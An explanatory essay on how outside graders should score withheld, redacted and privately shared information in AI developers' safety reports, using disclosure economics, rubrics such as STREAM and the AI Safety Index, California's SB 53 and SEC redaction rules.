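# How graders should score withheld, redacted and privately shared content in frontier AI safety reports

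## What safety reports leave out and what a grader must decide

AI developers publish a safety report with a new model. It describes the model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risk that the developer thinks remains. Developers also call it a system card, a model card or a model report. Much of it covers dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 compares the model's answers to 108 short-answer questions on laboratory protocols with those of 19 people with PhDs.

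The developer writes the report, often about tests it also designed, and usually in a hurry to release the product. Publication was voluntary at first. Three US state laws, some in force and some about to take effect, require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, along with the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A summary can be short, so the developer still chooses most of the detail.

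### Who grades the reports, and for whom

Outside graders score what developers publish against a rubric, a list of criteria that each name one item of information or one practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the main rubrics. The institute, a nonprofit, gathers evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven experts use it to assign letter grades. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a much narrower standard, with 28 criteria for how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which are their standing policies for identifying and managing dangerous capabilities in all their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators ranging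 from training data to energy use. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this third edition of the index as current in October 2026. Part of the fall may come from changes to the rubric, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy.

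Journalists are the most visible users of the grades. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) told a general audience that no company had scored above a C+ in the AI Safety Index. According to Wan and colleagues, the first Transparency Index, in 2023, influenced the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress. For the 2024 edition, developers made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for responding to the index. Exame suggests that businesses can use the grades to come up with questions for an AI supplier before signing a contract.

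### One fact, six treatments

A low score on a virology test can mean that the model knows little virology, or that the testers did not try very hard to draw out what it knows. Readers cannot tell which unless the report describes this effort, called elicitation. Testers can rephrase a question many times, let the model search scientific databases, give it longer to work, take several answers and keep the best, or train it further on the task. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single techniques of this kind raised benchmark scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models.

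A developer that tested its model thoroughly could handle that fact in any of the six ways below. The wording is invented, but some of the details follow a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues.

| Treatment | What a reader finds in the report |
|---|---|
| Published | "We asked the model to reason step by step in the role of a senior scientist, kept the best of five answers to each question, and gave it live access to PubMed but no other software. Each answer could take up to 120 seconds." |
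| Marked redaction | "We asked the model to [REDACTED, about 40 words], kept the best of five answers to each question, and gave it live access to PubMed but no other software." |
| Reasoned omission | "We do not describe our methods here, because they could help someone get dangerous answers out of the model." |
| Bare claim of private disclosure | "We gave a full account of our methods to the UK AI Security Institute." |
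| Attestation | The same sentence, with a public statement by the institute that it read the account of the prompts, tools and time limits and considers the effort thorough. |
| Silence | A test score, and not a word about how the testers got it. |

In this report, a marked redaction shows the reader where something is missing and how much. In a reasoned omission, the developer explains why it left information out, most often because it is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. A private disclosure goes to an evaluator, an auditor or a government AI institute (a state body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)). The disclosure is a bare claim while only the developer vouches for it. It becomes an attestation when an independent party publicly states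 what it saw and concluded. Silence covers everything the developer neither provides nor admits to leaving out.

Actual reports mix these treatments. Another sample text by McCaslin and colleagues combines a reasoned omission with partial disclosure. Its fictional developer declines to describe some internal tests because of information hazards, but discloses that they covered 12 threat scenarios and did not warrant a higher risk rating.

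Safety reports often omit how developers elicited a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute looked for elicitation methods in the documentation of nine companies' flagship models, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. It recorded "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Anthropic had described letting Claude Opus 4.7 reason at length and use specialised biology tools, and had also tested versions without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The only technique recorded for xAI's Grok 4.1 is using versions with the safeguards removed. A grader will therefore often face a report that describes one part of the elicitation and omits the rest.

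Some information missing from a report is available in another document. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a longer document on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for more detail on its evaluations. The Future of Life Institute gave Google credit for the elicitation methods described there. Under STREAM, the same methods would get no credit, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have the evidence in one place and so count only what is in the report itself. The two graders could therefore score Google differently while agreeing on the facts.

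### Three things a grade can measure

A grade for a safety report can measure what the public can see, whether the developer did the safety work, or whether the model is safe. People who see a letter or a percentage in the news may well assume it measures the model's safety, but most rubrics measure something else.

STREAM measures only what the public can see. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed, provided it contains what an outsider needs to discover the flaws. They warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. The Transparency Index also measures only what the public can see.

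The AI Safety Index is harder to classify because it grades both the work companies do and what they show the public. The Future of Life Institute says that the index's risk assessment domain covers assessments that companies have carried out, but the elicitation indicator within that domain measures how clearly a company explains its methods. A separate domain covers the models' results on safety benchmarks. The overall grade averages all of these, and the institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

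How a grader should treat the six versions in the table depends on which of the three the grader has in mind. A public score counts only what any reader can see, so the published version does best and the redacted one keeps credit for whatever survives the redaction. Readers can't examine the method in any of the other four, even where an institute has confirmed it. A strict public score would therefore give the attested report and the silent one the same mark for elicitation, which looks harsh but correctly reflects what the public can examine.

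If the grade is meant to show whether the developer did the work, an institute's confirmation is strong evidence. In one respect it is better than publication, because a published account is only the developer's word until somebody checks it. Publication has its own advantage, which is that anyone can check the account, including people the developer would not have chosen. A bare claim and a reasoned omission count for something, since a developer takes a risk by lying in a published document, but neither gives a grader much to test. If the report is silent, a grader can't tell whether the developer did eight weeks of careful work or none.

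None of the six versions settles whether the model is safe. Testers who uncover a dangerous ability deserve the same marks for reporting as testers who try equally hard and find nothing. Withholding details can improve safety, because working instructions for getting past a model's safeguards are useful to the people the safeguards are there to stop. An omission might therefore raise a safety grade even though it has to lower a public score.

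### How a criterion becomes a number

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) sets a "minimum" for each criterion and a further requirement for "full credit", and the grader awards one of three marks.

- Satisfied, 1 point: the report contains everything in the minimum and all or most of what full credit requires.
- Partially satisfied, 0.5 points: the report contains everything in the minimum, but important information is missing.
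- Not satisfied, 0 points: the report falls short of the minimum.

For elicitation, the developer must at least briefly describe how the testers prompted the model and sampled its answers, and state whether the model had tools or scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps). If the testers trained the model further for the test, the developer should describe that too. For full credit, the developer must also explain how the testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible, and give the limits on time or length, the sampling settings, and the data behind any extra training.

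The published version in the table earns half a point on this scale. It meets the minimum and gives a time limit, but it omits the sampling settings and does not explain how the testers arrived at their prompts. A developer that published every setting but did not say whether the model had tools would get 0, because detail from the full-credit list does not normally make up for a missing minimum item.

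The redacted version lacks the description of the prompts, which is part of the minimum, so on a literal reading it loses even the half point and scores 0. The reasoned omission, the bare claim and the silent report also score 0. Only the attested version avoids the penalty, because the standard's general rule lifts it for sensitive details that an independent party has received and attested to.

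The grader repeats this scoring for each chemical or biological test in the report, except for five criteria on the overall interpretation of the results, which apply once. A single zero barely changes the total, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies all 28 criteria. Withholding one paragraph about prompting can therefore keep a report from meeting that standard.

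The AI Safety Index has no comparable formula. Its evidence sheet records an omission as "Not Mentioned", and each panellist decides how much that should count towards a letter grade for the whole domain. The Future of Life Institute sets no weights and keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider cannot work out how much a given omission lowered a company's grade.

### The grader's dilemma

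Suppose two developers publish the same sentence, saying that their elicitation methods are too dangerous to describe. One spent weeks finding prompts that reliably produce hazardous answers. The other ran the test once with default settings and copied the sentence from its competitor. A grader cannot tell them apart from the reports alone.

If the grader gives credit for a sentence saying that details were withheld, a careless developer gets a point for work it never did, and others will notice how easy the point was to get. If the grader gives no credit, a careful developer that withheld a risky method scores no better than one that said nothing, and worse than one that published such a method in full. The careful developer then has a reason to publish more than it should next time.

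McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, so a grader has reason not to take a company's account of its own safety on trust. They also list details that nobody should publish, such as how to carry out the critical steps of a biological attack. They want a standard that developers cannot satisfy superficially and that never pushes anyone to publish hazardous details, and these two goals are in tension when a report withholds content. Because they want different graders to reach similar marks as well, the standard cannot let each grader decide which developers' reasons for withholding sound sincere.

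The conflict is limited, though, because McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and people who knew how the major companies run these tests before settling the criteria, and changed or dropped those the reviewers flagged as sensitive. Most of what the remaining criteria ask for should be safe to publish. For example, the number of answers sampled per question and the time allowed for each are of little use to an attacker, so a developer that also withholds those details needs a better reason than the danger of its prompts.

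## Silence: what a grader can infer when a report says nothing

When a safety report does not mention a test, the developer may never have run it, may have run it and disliked the result, or may have thought the result not worth including. A grader can't tell which from the omission alone. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their starting point is that a buyer should assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet.

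### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and it is easy to apply to safety reports. Suppose every developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The result is a whole number from 1 (alarming) to 5 (reassuring), and all five results are equally common. Each developer wants readers to think as well of its model as possible. It can publish its true result or nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

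1. If nobody publishes, readers have only the average to go on and treat every model as a 3.
2. Developers with a 4 or a 5 then do better by publishing. Only the 1s, 2s and 3s are still silent, so readers lower their estimate for a silent developer to 2.
3. A developer with a 3 doesn't want to pass for a 2, so it publishes as well. The estimate for the rest falls to 1.5.
4. A developer with a 2 publishes for the same reason. Only the 1s stay silent, and readers know it.

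Economists call this unravelling. If it happened with safety reports, a grader could assume that every missing result was the worst possible one. Graders would also have little need for rubrics, since developers would publish nearly everything voluntarily.

AI companies plainly don't all disclose as much as unravelling would predict. In the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five of the best-known companies, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to stand out. Under unravelling, the most open of the five would have pulled ahead and forced the others to follow.

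### Where the argument breaks down

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if publishing is costly. Suppose the cost hurts a developer as much as a 1.2-point drop in readers' estimate. Developers with a 5 publish first, and those with a 4 follow once the estimate for silent developers has fallen to 2.5. That leaves the 1s, 2s and 3s, with an estimate of 2. A developer with a 3 would gain one point by publishing, less than the 1.2 it would lose, so it stays silent. The silent developers now include some with mediocre results as well as those with alarming ones, and a grader who assumed that a silent developer had a 1 would be wrong two times in three.

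Staff have to write safety reports, competitors read them, and some details are dangerous to print. McCaslin and colleagues describe several in-house teams and outside evaluators working on the tests under intense time pressure, so some omissions are probably things nobody had time to write up. The Transparency Index also reflects effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for it scored considerably higher than the others.

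A grader can check the excuse that disclosure is too burdensome against what competitors publish. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, plus some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions were a reward programme for reporting flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting data. Where Anthropic published an item and OpenAI did not, burden is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's silence, although the two companies may have different secrets to protect.

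Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that readers know the developer has a result. Suppose 40% of developers never ran the test, and their models are no better or worse on average than the rest. A developer with a 1 or a 2 can now stay silent, and readers can't tell it from one that never ran the test. Of every 64 silent developers, 40 have no result to hide, so readers' estimate for a silent developer settles at about 2.4, and a developer with a 3 still publishes. Silence still lowers readers' estimate, but by much less than the original argument implies.

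This is the most important exception for safety reports because outsiders usually don't know which tests a developer ran. A grader can look for evidence of cost, but will find no evidence of an unreported test unless an employee or a journalist reveals it.

The argument also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that many people do not. In their laboratory game, which closely resembles the example above, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high guesses, so a sender with a low number had a reason to hide it. Showing the number was free, and senders could not lie about it. In theory, senders should hide only 1s, and a receiver who sees no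 number should guess 1.

Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. The experimenters also asked the players what they expected of each other, and found that how much senders withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would react. Senders' expectations were right on average, so withholding a low number was often a sensible response to trusting receivers.

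Professional graders, unlike the players, presumably know that silence can hide bad results. But they rarely get the feedback that Jin and colleagues found important, because most silent developers never reveal what they had. Ordinary readers of safety reports are in a worse position because they may not notice that a test is missing, whereas a receiver in the game could always see that the sender had withheld something. Scoring the missing test as zero at least makes the gap visible to these readers.

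### How likely is it that a silent developer ran the test?

A grader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much to infer from silence. If 60 of 100 developers ran a certain test, the inference depends on how many of those 60 publish the result.

| | 80% of testers publish | 30% of testers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test and published | 48 | 18 |
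| Ran the test and stayed silent | 12 | 42 |
| Never ran the test | 40 | 40 |
| Chance that a silent developer ran it | 12 / 52 = 0.23 | 42 / 82 = 0.51 |

If a share *p* of developers ran the test and a share *d* of those publish, the chance that a silent developer ran it is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Before opening the report, a grader would put the chance that the developer ran the test at 0.60. If most developers who run the test publish their results, silence lowers that chance to 0.23 and gives the grader decent grounds to suspect that the developer never ran it. If few publish, the chance barely falls. If none did, it would stay at 0.60, because silence would then be no evidence of whether any one developer had run the test.

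The Transparency Index comes close to this last case on some indicators. In its first edition, 82 of the 100 indicators were each satisfied by at least one of the ten companies. For the other 18, a grader could learn nothing about a company by comparing its silence with its competitors' reports. In the 2025 edition, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This is a serious gap, because a model can do well on such a test by having seen the answers, but it doesn't help a grader distinguish one company from another.

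The answer also depends heavily on how likely the grader thought it was that the developer ran the test before reading the report. Suppose a grader believes that 90% of large developers and 20% of small ones run the test, and that 80% of testers in both groups publish the results. The probability that a silent developer ran the test is then 0.64 if it is large and 0.05 if it is small. Both reports omit the same information, so the difference comes entirely from the grader's prior assumptions. Scoring on these probabilities would reward large companies for their reputation.

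What a grader can infer from silence also depends on national context. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments, partly because of what their regulators expect. If companies in one country rarely publish a certain kind of result, silence from any one of them is weaker evidence that it hasn't done the work. The grader still has to use judgment to decide which companies to compare.

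A grader can also use silence to infer something about the model, not just whether the test took place. Suppose 45 of the 60 developers that tested got reassuring results and published them, while the 15 with alarming results kept quiet. The 55 silent developers are then those 15 and the 40 that never tested. If a quarter of the untested models would also have produced alarming results, 25 of the 55 silent developers (45%) have a worrying model, compared with 25% of all developers. Silence therefore makes a worrying model more likely in this example, even though most silent developers never tested and have no results to hide.

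### How the AI Safety Index treats missing evidence

The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on companies' own published documents, which it prefers to secondary reporting. It adds outside benchmark results and news reports, which occasionally reveal practices a company hasn't disclosed. The institute says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. In the July 2026 edition, it also says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

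Together these limitations put an honest but silent company at a disadvantage. It gets little or no credit for work it did but didn't describe, while a company that described work it never did would get credit unless someone exposed the false claim. The classic argument about silence assumes that published statements are true, and graders have to assume this too, though they have much less reason to.

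One of the institute's remedies is to choose indicators that show meaningful differences between companies. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their model weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft, so the institute instead looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare companies, but it also means that when the whole industry keeps quiet about a practice, the practice drops out of the index and no company loses points.

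Graders can also ask companies about what their reports leave out. In April 2026 the institute emailed the nine companies a survey of 35 questions on topics they tend to publish little about, such as whistleblower protection and the independence of their outside evaluators. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered before.

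The institute prints companies' full survey answers in an appendix, so they are public and anyone can quote them back to the company later. Reviewers see the answers highlighted next to the rest of the evidence. The answers are only the company's own claims, but they fill some of the gaps in what it has disclosed. Participation is a separate indicator, so ignoring the survey counts against a company.

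A direct question also makes silence more informative. If a report doesn't mention whistleblowers, the author may not have thought of them. A company that received 16 questions about whistleblowing and answered none can't say it overlooked the subject. It may still have had reasons unrelated to its policies, such as a shortage of staff or a low opinion of the index.

When the evidence stayed thin, the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret it. Some found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. All three got an F for governance. The lack of reports is weak evidence of good conduct, because a company that effectively silences its critics would also have none.

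Being candid can also count against a company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when its external testing took place relative to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute's recommendations to OpenAI now include assessing such risks before broad internal use. The companies that didn't disclose their timing received no such recommendation, although the reviewers had no evidence that they did any better.

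### How the Transparency Index treats non-disclosure

The Transparency Index has a simpler rule. Each of its 100 indicators comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good disclosure. A company gets the point if it discloses enough and zero otherwise, whatever its reason for withholding. The index does not estimate what a silent company probably does.

Such a rule is fair only if the graders have searched thoroughly. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition did not supply their own report, so Wan and colleagues searched for the information themselves. They used AI agents to find more and checked every item the agents returned. A zero for one of these six therefore means the team searched and found no adequate disclosure, which does not prove that none exists.

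A grader can learn more about a silence from a developer's earlier disclosures than from its score. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power it had used for training and an estimate of the energy consumed, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours. In 2025 it published neither. The company had shown it could make these estimates, so the innocent explanation in Dye's model, that it has nothing to report, is hard to believe. It may have skipped the calculation for its newer AI model, but a grader could reasonably ask why.

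The 2024 edition also gives a rough idea of how often silence means "not told". That year the team began asking companies to submit reports, and new information accounted for about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Much of the new information in that edition concerned matters like computing power and usage policies, which a company knows about whether or not it publishes them. A grader who had taken these three companies' earlier silence to mean "not done" would have been wrong many times.

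Several companies stated for the first time that they had not used human labour to create training data. Until then, readers could not tell these companies from ones that employed thousands of people to write examples but preferred not to discuss it.

### Requiring developers to say what they did not do

A rubric can require such statements from the start. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, requires them for only some items.

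| Item | What the developer has to report | If the report is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (how well people do on the same test) | The baseline, or why there is none and what the developer compared the model with instead | It fails |
| Automated grading of answers | Whether testers compared the automated grader with human or other automated graders | It fails |
| Advance registration | Whether the developer registered in advance what results would prove its conclusions wrong | It loses credit |
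| Further training for the test | A description, if the testers did any | It can pass |
| Disagreement over the results | Any notable disagreement about what they mean | It can pass |

The human baseline criteria are the best designed of these because a report that never mentions baselines fails them whether or not the developer used one. A developer that used a baseline has to describe the people in it and how they performed, and one that didn't has to explain why not.

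McCaslin and colleagues include a criterion that requires every report to state how the test was scored. Their separate criteria for automated grading apply only if a model graded the answers, so without this requirement a developer could avoid them by not mentioning that it used a model.

The last two rows have no comparable safeguard. If a report doesn't mention further training, either there wasn't any or the developer left it out, and the grader has no basis for taking marks off. The same goes for disagreements, since a team that argued for a week about whether the model was dangerous can produce the same report as a team that agreed at once. Any criterion qualified by "where applicable" has this weakness, because only the developer knows whether it applies. Some rubrics also drop items that don't apply from the total, so silence can raise a percentage score.

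The fix is usually to replace "describe any" with "state whether". A developer whose staff all agreed would then write one sentence saying so and get the credit. A developer that suppressed a dispute would have to write something false, which is riskier than leaving the dispute out because former employees can contradict a published sentence. A developer can still decide that a disagreement wasn't "notable", so a better criterion would say whose disagreement counts, for instance that of anyone who took part in the decision to release the model.

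Statements of absence also address the problem Dye identified. If the 40 developers that never ran the test say so, the only silent ones are those with something to hide, and readers can again assume the worst. This works only if developers don't lose too much by admitting the truth. Graders can give full credit for "we did not test this" when they are grading reporting, since readers have learned what they needed to know. They can't do so when they are grading safety work, which gives a developer that expects such a grade a reason to stay quiet.

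### Does a zero confuse "not done" with "not told"?

Developers can object that scoring silence as zero gives the same score to a company that did careful work but left it out of the report and a company that did nothing. In the Bayesian example, if 80% of the developers who run the test publish the result, 23% of the silent developers ran it. If only 30% publish, 51% of the silent developers ran it, and a grader who read every zero as "not done" would be wrong about half of them.

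McCaslin and colleagues answer this well by having STREAM grade only the reporting. A zero means only that the reader can't find the information, which is equally true of both companies. The careful company can raise its score by publishing what it already knows, unless the details are dangerous, an exception that needs its own rules.

A grader who gives a report zero for saying nothing can't use the same zero to judge the company's safety work. The Future of Life Institute says that no company conducts human uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful, on the flagship models in its index. Unless a company has itself said that it runs no such trials, the evidence shows only that nobody has reported one. The institute's claim may well be true, since these trials are expensive and a developer would probably want credit for one. But four of the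 nine companies did not answer the survey, and the institute acknowledges that it can't see what companies don't disclose.

Even for a grader who wants to measure safety work, it would be a mistake to score silent developers by the probability that they did it, because each would get more credit the less the industry published. A silent developer would get 0.23 of a point when most testers publish and 0.51 when few do. The higher score is slightly more than a partly satisfied criterion gets under STREAM. Scoring silence as zero does not have this effect, provided that the grade is explicitly for disclosure.

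Readers will still misunderstand a zero with no explanation, so the grader should also record what the report contains. "Not reported", "reported as not done" and "reported as done" are enough for most criteria. "Not reported" would earn no credit for disclosure, while either of the other entries could earn full credit if the report included the required details. Anyone judging the safety work could use the same entries, counting "reported as not done" as a failure and "not reported" as unknown.

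## Redaction: what a marked gap should still tell the reader

When a developer marks a redaction, readers at least know that it had something to report. But if the redaction is unexplained, they can't tell whether it hides a recipe for a pathogen or an embarrassing test result, and they have much the same reason to suspect the worst as if the developer had said nothing. The developer can ease that suspicion by describing what kind of information it removed without revealing the information itself.

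### Five facts about a gap

A useful marker gives the reader five facts. The wording in the table is made up, and a developer could publish all the informative versions without disclosing anything dangerous.

| Fact | Uninformative version | Informative version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | "We have removed some details from this document." | A bracket in the sentence where the text stood |
| Length | "[REDACTED]" | "[REDACTED, about 600 words]" |
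| Kind of content | "[Sensitive material]" | "[Four steps of a laboratory protocol]" |
| Reason | "Removed for confidentiality" | "Removed because the steps would help someone make a virus more dangerous" |
| Whether the conclusion depends on it | Nothing | "Our risk rating would be the same without this test." |

The last fact matters most, and developers have the least incentive to state it. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 41% on a virology test, below the 50% at which it would have delayed the release. Readers can still check the comparison behind the release decision if the developer redacts 1,000 words of test questions, but not if it redacts only the 50% figure. A grader who counted missing words would wrongly treat the first redaction as more serious.

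A developer can also admit that its conclusion depends on the missing text. Readers then know they are taking the conclusion on trust, and a grader of reporting should give credit for the admission. If the developer says that nothing depends on the missing text, it can't later cite that text as its best evidence.

Some outside reviewers get to read the full version and can apply harder tests. The research nonprofit METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), assessed redactions on four points:

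- the general nature and scope of what the developer removed
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any redaction was material to METR's own disagreements with the document.

A grader with only the public version can't apply the last two tests properly, but it can check whether the five facts are there and whether they fit together. For example, it should question an "intellectual property" label on a passage in the middle of a list of failed safety tests.

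### STREAM's redacted test question

McCaslin and colleagues want a report to include at least one example question from each test, with an answer, so that readers can see how hard the test is and how it relates to the threat. In a test about biological weapons, a real question and a good answer may be among the most dangerous information the developer has. The minimum for this criterion therefore allows the developer to redact major parts of the example, as long as the rest still shows how complex the task is. For full credit, the developer must also state whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance to the threat.

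As an example, McCaslin and colleagues wrote a fictional question, BAM-23, from a test on modifying biological agents. It requires a detailed protocol for enhancing some characteristic of a pathogen through genetic modification. They black out the characteristic and the pathogen but leave the rest visible, including the four things an answer must contain: genetic targets, step-by-step laboratory procedures, safety considerations, and ways to verify the enhancement. They also leave in the instruction that the model should assume access to a BSL-3 laboratory, the second-highest level of biological containment.

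Most of the sample answer is redacted: the gene cluster, the modification, four protocol steps of about 600 words in total, and three containment procedures of about 450 words. A careful reader can still learn a good deal from what is left.

- The model has to write a long plan, so it can't score well by guessing as it might on a multiple-choice test.
- The missing steps average about 150 words each, which suggests specific instructions and not a line of textbook advice.
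- The assumption of a high-containment laboratory limits which threats the question can represent. Elsewhere McCaslin and colleagues give a sample threat model about novices with roughly $15,000, and BAM-23 would be a poor match for it.
- The question asks for four things, but the outline of the answer shows only three. The methods for verifying the enhancement may be somewhere in the missing protocol steps, or the answer may have scored highly without them. A reader can reasonably ask the developer which it was.

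The last two points are objections to the test itself, and a reader can raise them even though the redactions cover more than 1,000 words. The reader couldn't have done so if the example had said only "[REDACTED QUESTION]" and "[REDACTED ANSWER]". The reader still can't check whether the answer is scientifically correct, because that requires the missing biology.

The fictional developer adds that BAM-23 is at the 54th percentile for difficulty and has a typical level of technical detail. This meets most of the requirements for full credit. A strict grader might also want a sentence on whether the question's relevance to the threat is typical, although McCaslin and colleagues present the example as a model.

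BAM-23 earns its credit without outside confirmation because the criterion permits redaction. The elicitation criterion does not, so a developer can lose all its credit there by blacking out 40 words about prompts. This difference makes sense because an example can still show what a test is like after most of its content is removed, whereas a description of prompts conveys very little without the prompts themselves. A rubric should therefore specify, for each criterion, what must remain after redaction.

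### SaferAI's criterion for published risk models

SaferAI's ratings of company safety frameworks include a criterion for risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model could lead to harm. A company should use them for every type of risk it has identified and publish them "with potentially dangerous information redacted". The criterion is worth 4 points out of 100, because it makes up 40% of the mark for risk modelling, which is 40% of the mark for risk identification, which is 25% of the overall rating.

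The Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's scores for five companies in July 2025. The table also shows scores for two related criteria, which cover whether each company precisely defines its method for building risk models and whether third parties have validated those models.

| Company | Risk models used and published | Points towards the overall 100 | Method precisely defined | Third-party validation |
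|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90% | 3.6 | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 3.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 2.0 | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

One percentage covers several requirements, so it is hard to know why a company got a given score. A company with 50% could have published full risk models for half its risks, thin models for all of them, or good models with too much blacked out. The scores also don't show whether SaferAI took marks off for a badly explained redaction. Anyone adapting the criterion should split it into three questions: does the company have a risk model for each risk, has it published the model, and can a reader follow the path from the AI model to the harm once the dangerous details are removed?

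OpenAI's scores show why the split would help. It scored 75% for using and publishing risk models but only 10% for defining how it builds them. Published models are less useful if readers can't tell why the company included some paths to harm and left out others. A description of the method would usually be safer to publish than the models themselves.

The wording also excuses redactions only of dangerous information. Under a literal reading, a company that redacted a risk model to protect its trade secrets could not claim the points, even if the secret was real. California's legislators allowed redactions on broader grounds.

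### What California allows developers to redact

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it is required to publish when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction permits, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

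The character and the justification correspond to two of the five facts, the kind of content and the reason. The clause doesn't mention length or place, or require the developer to say whether its conclusion depends on the missing text. It also lets the developer decide how much it can safely say about a redaction, so in an extreme case the developer could argue that even naming the subject would be dangerous.

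Under the five-year rule, officials can ask for the unredacted text if a dispute arises, but the clause does not require the developer to send it to anyone. A separate duty requires large developers to file confidential summaries with California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their own models, and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developers set. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. An official could therefore know a good deal about a model that a company uses only internally without having seen the paragraph the company blacked out of a public report.

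A more serious weakness is that developers must explain redactions but not omissions. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, which leave things out by definition. A developer that blacks out one paragraph in a detailed account of a test has to justify the gap, but it may have nothing to justify if it writes a shorter account without that paragraph. This makes a thin summary safer for the developer than a full one with redactions. A summary that misrepresents the results could still break the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

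A grader can correct for this by never scoring an explained redaction below an unexplained absence of the same information. The grader should also check which law a developer is relying on for a redaction. One that satisfies California's clause doesn't automatically satisfy New York's RAISE Act or Illinois' SB 315, which are separate statutes.

### How securities law handles the same problem

American companies listed on a stock exchange face a similar choice. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to file their important contracts publicly, as exhibits to their reports, and some contain prices or technical details that competitors would like to see. Until 2019, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *SEC overhauls confidential treatment request regime*, a company that wanted to omit such details had to send the SEC an application that identified the exact text, stated the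 legal grounds and explained why investors didn't need the information.

Since April 2, 2019, companies have been able to redact contracts without applying first if the information is not material (important to investors) and publishing it would cause competitive harm. According to KMK Law's *Procedures for exhibit redactions and confidential treatment extensions*, the SEC tells companies to mark redactions with a note in the exhibit index, a statement on the exhibit itself and brackets wherever text is missing. Readers can therefore use the index to find every redacted contract and the brackets to find every gap.

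The SEC later loosened the second condition as well. Troutman Pepper's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* explains that a company no longer has to show that publication would hurt it. The information only has to be of a type that the company customarily and actually treats as private, a test that a habitually secretive company will easily meet.

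One would expect companies to redact more once they could do it without an application, since applying took time and legal fees and an official could refuse. To measure how much more they redacted, a researcher would have to compare the share of contracts with redactions before and after the rules changed in April 2019. To learn whether the extra redactions hid anything investors needed, the researcher would then have to check the missing text against what later came out. Counting redactions would also miss information that companies keep out of the contract altogether. Loan agreements, for instance, often refer to separate fee letters that stay confidential, so a contract with no redactions can still omit part of the price.

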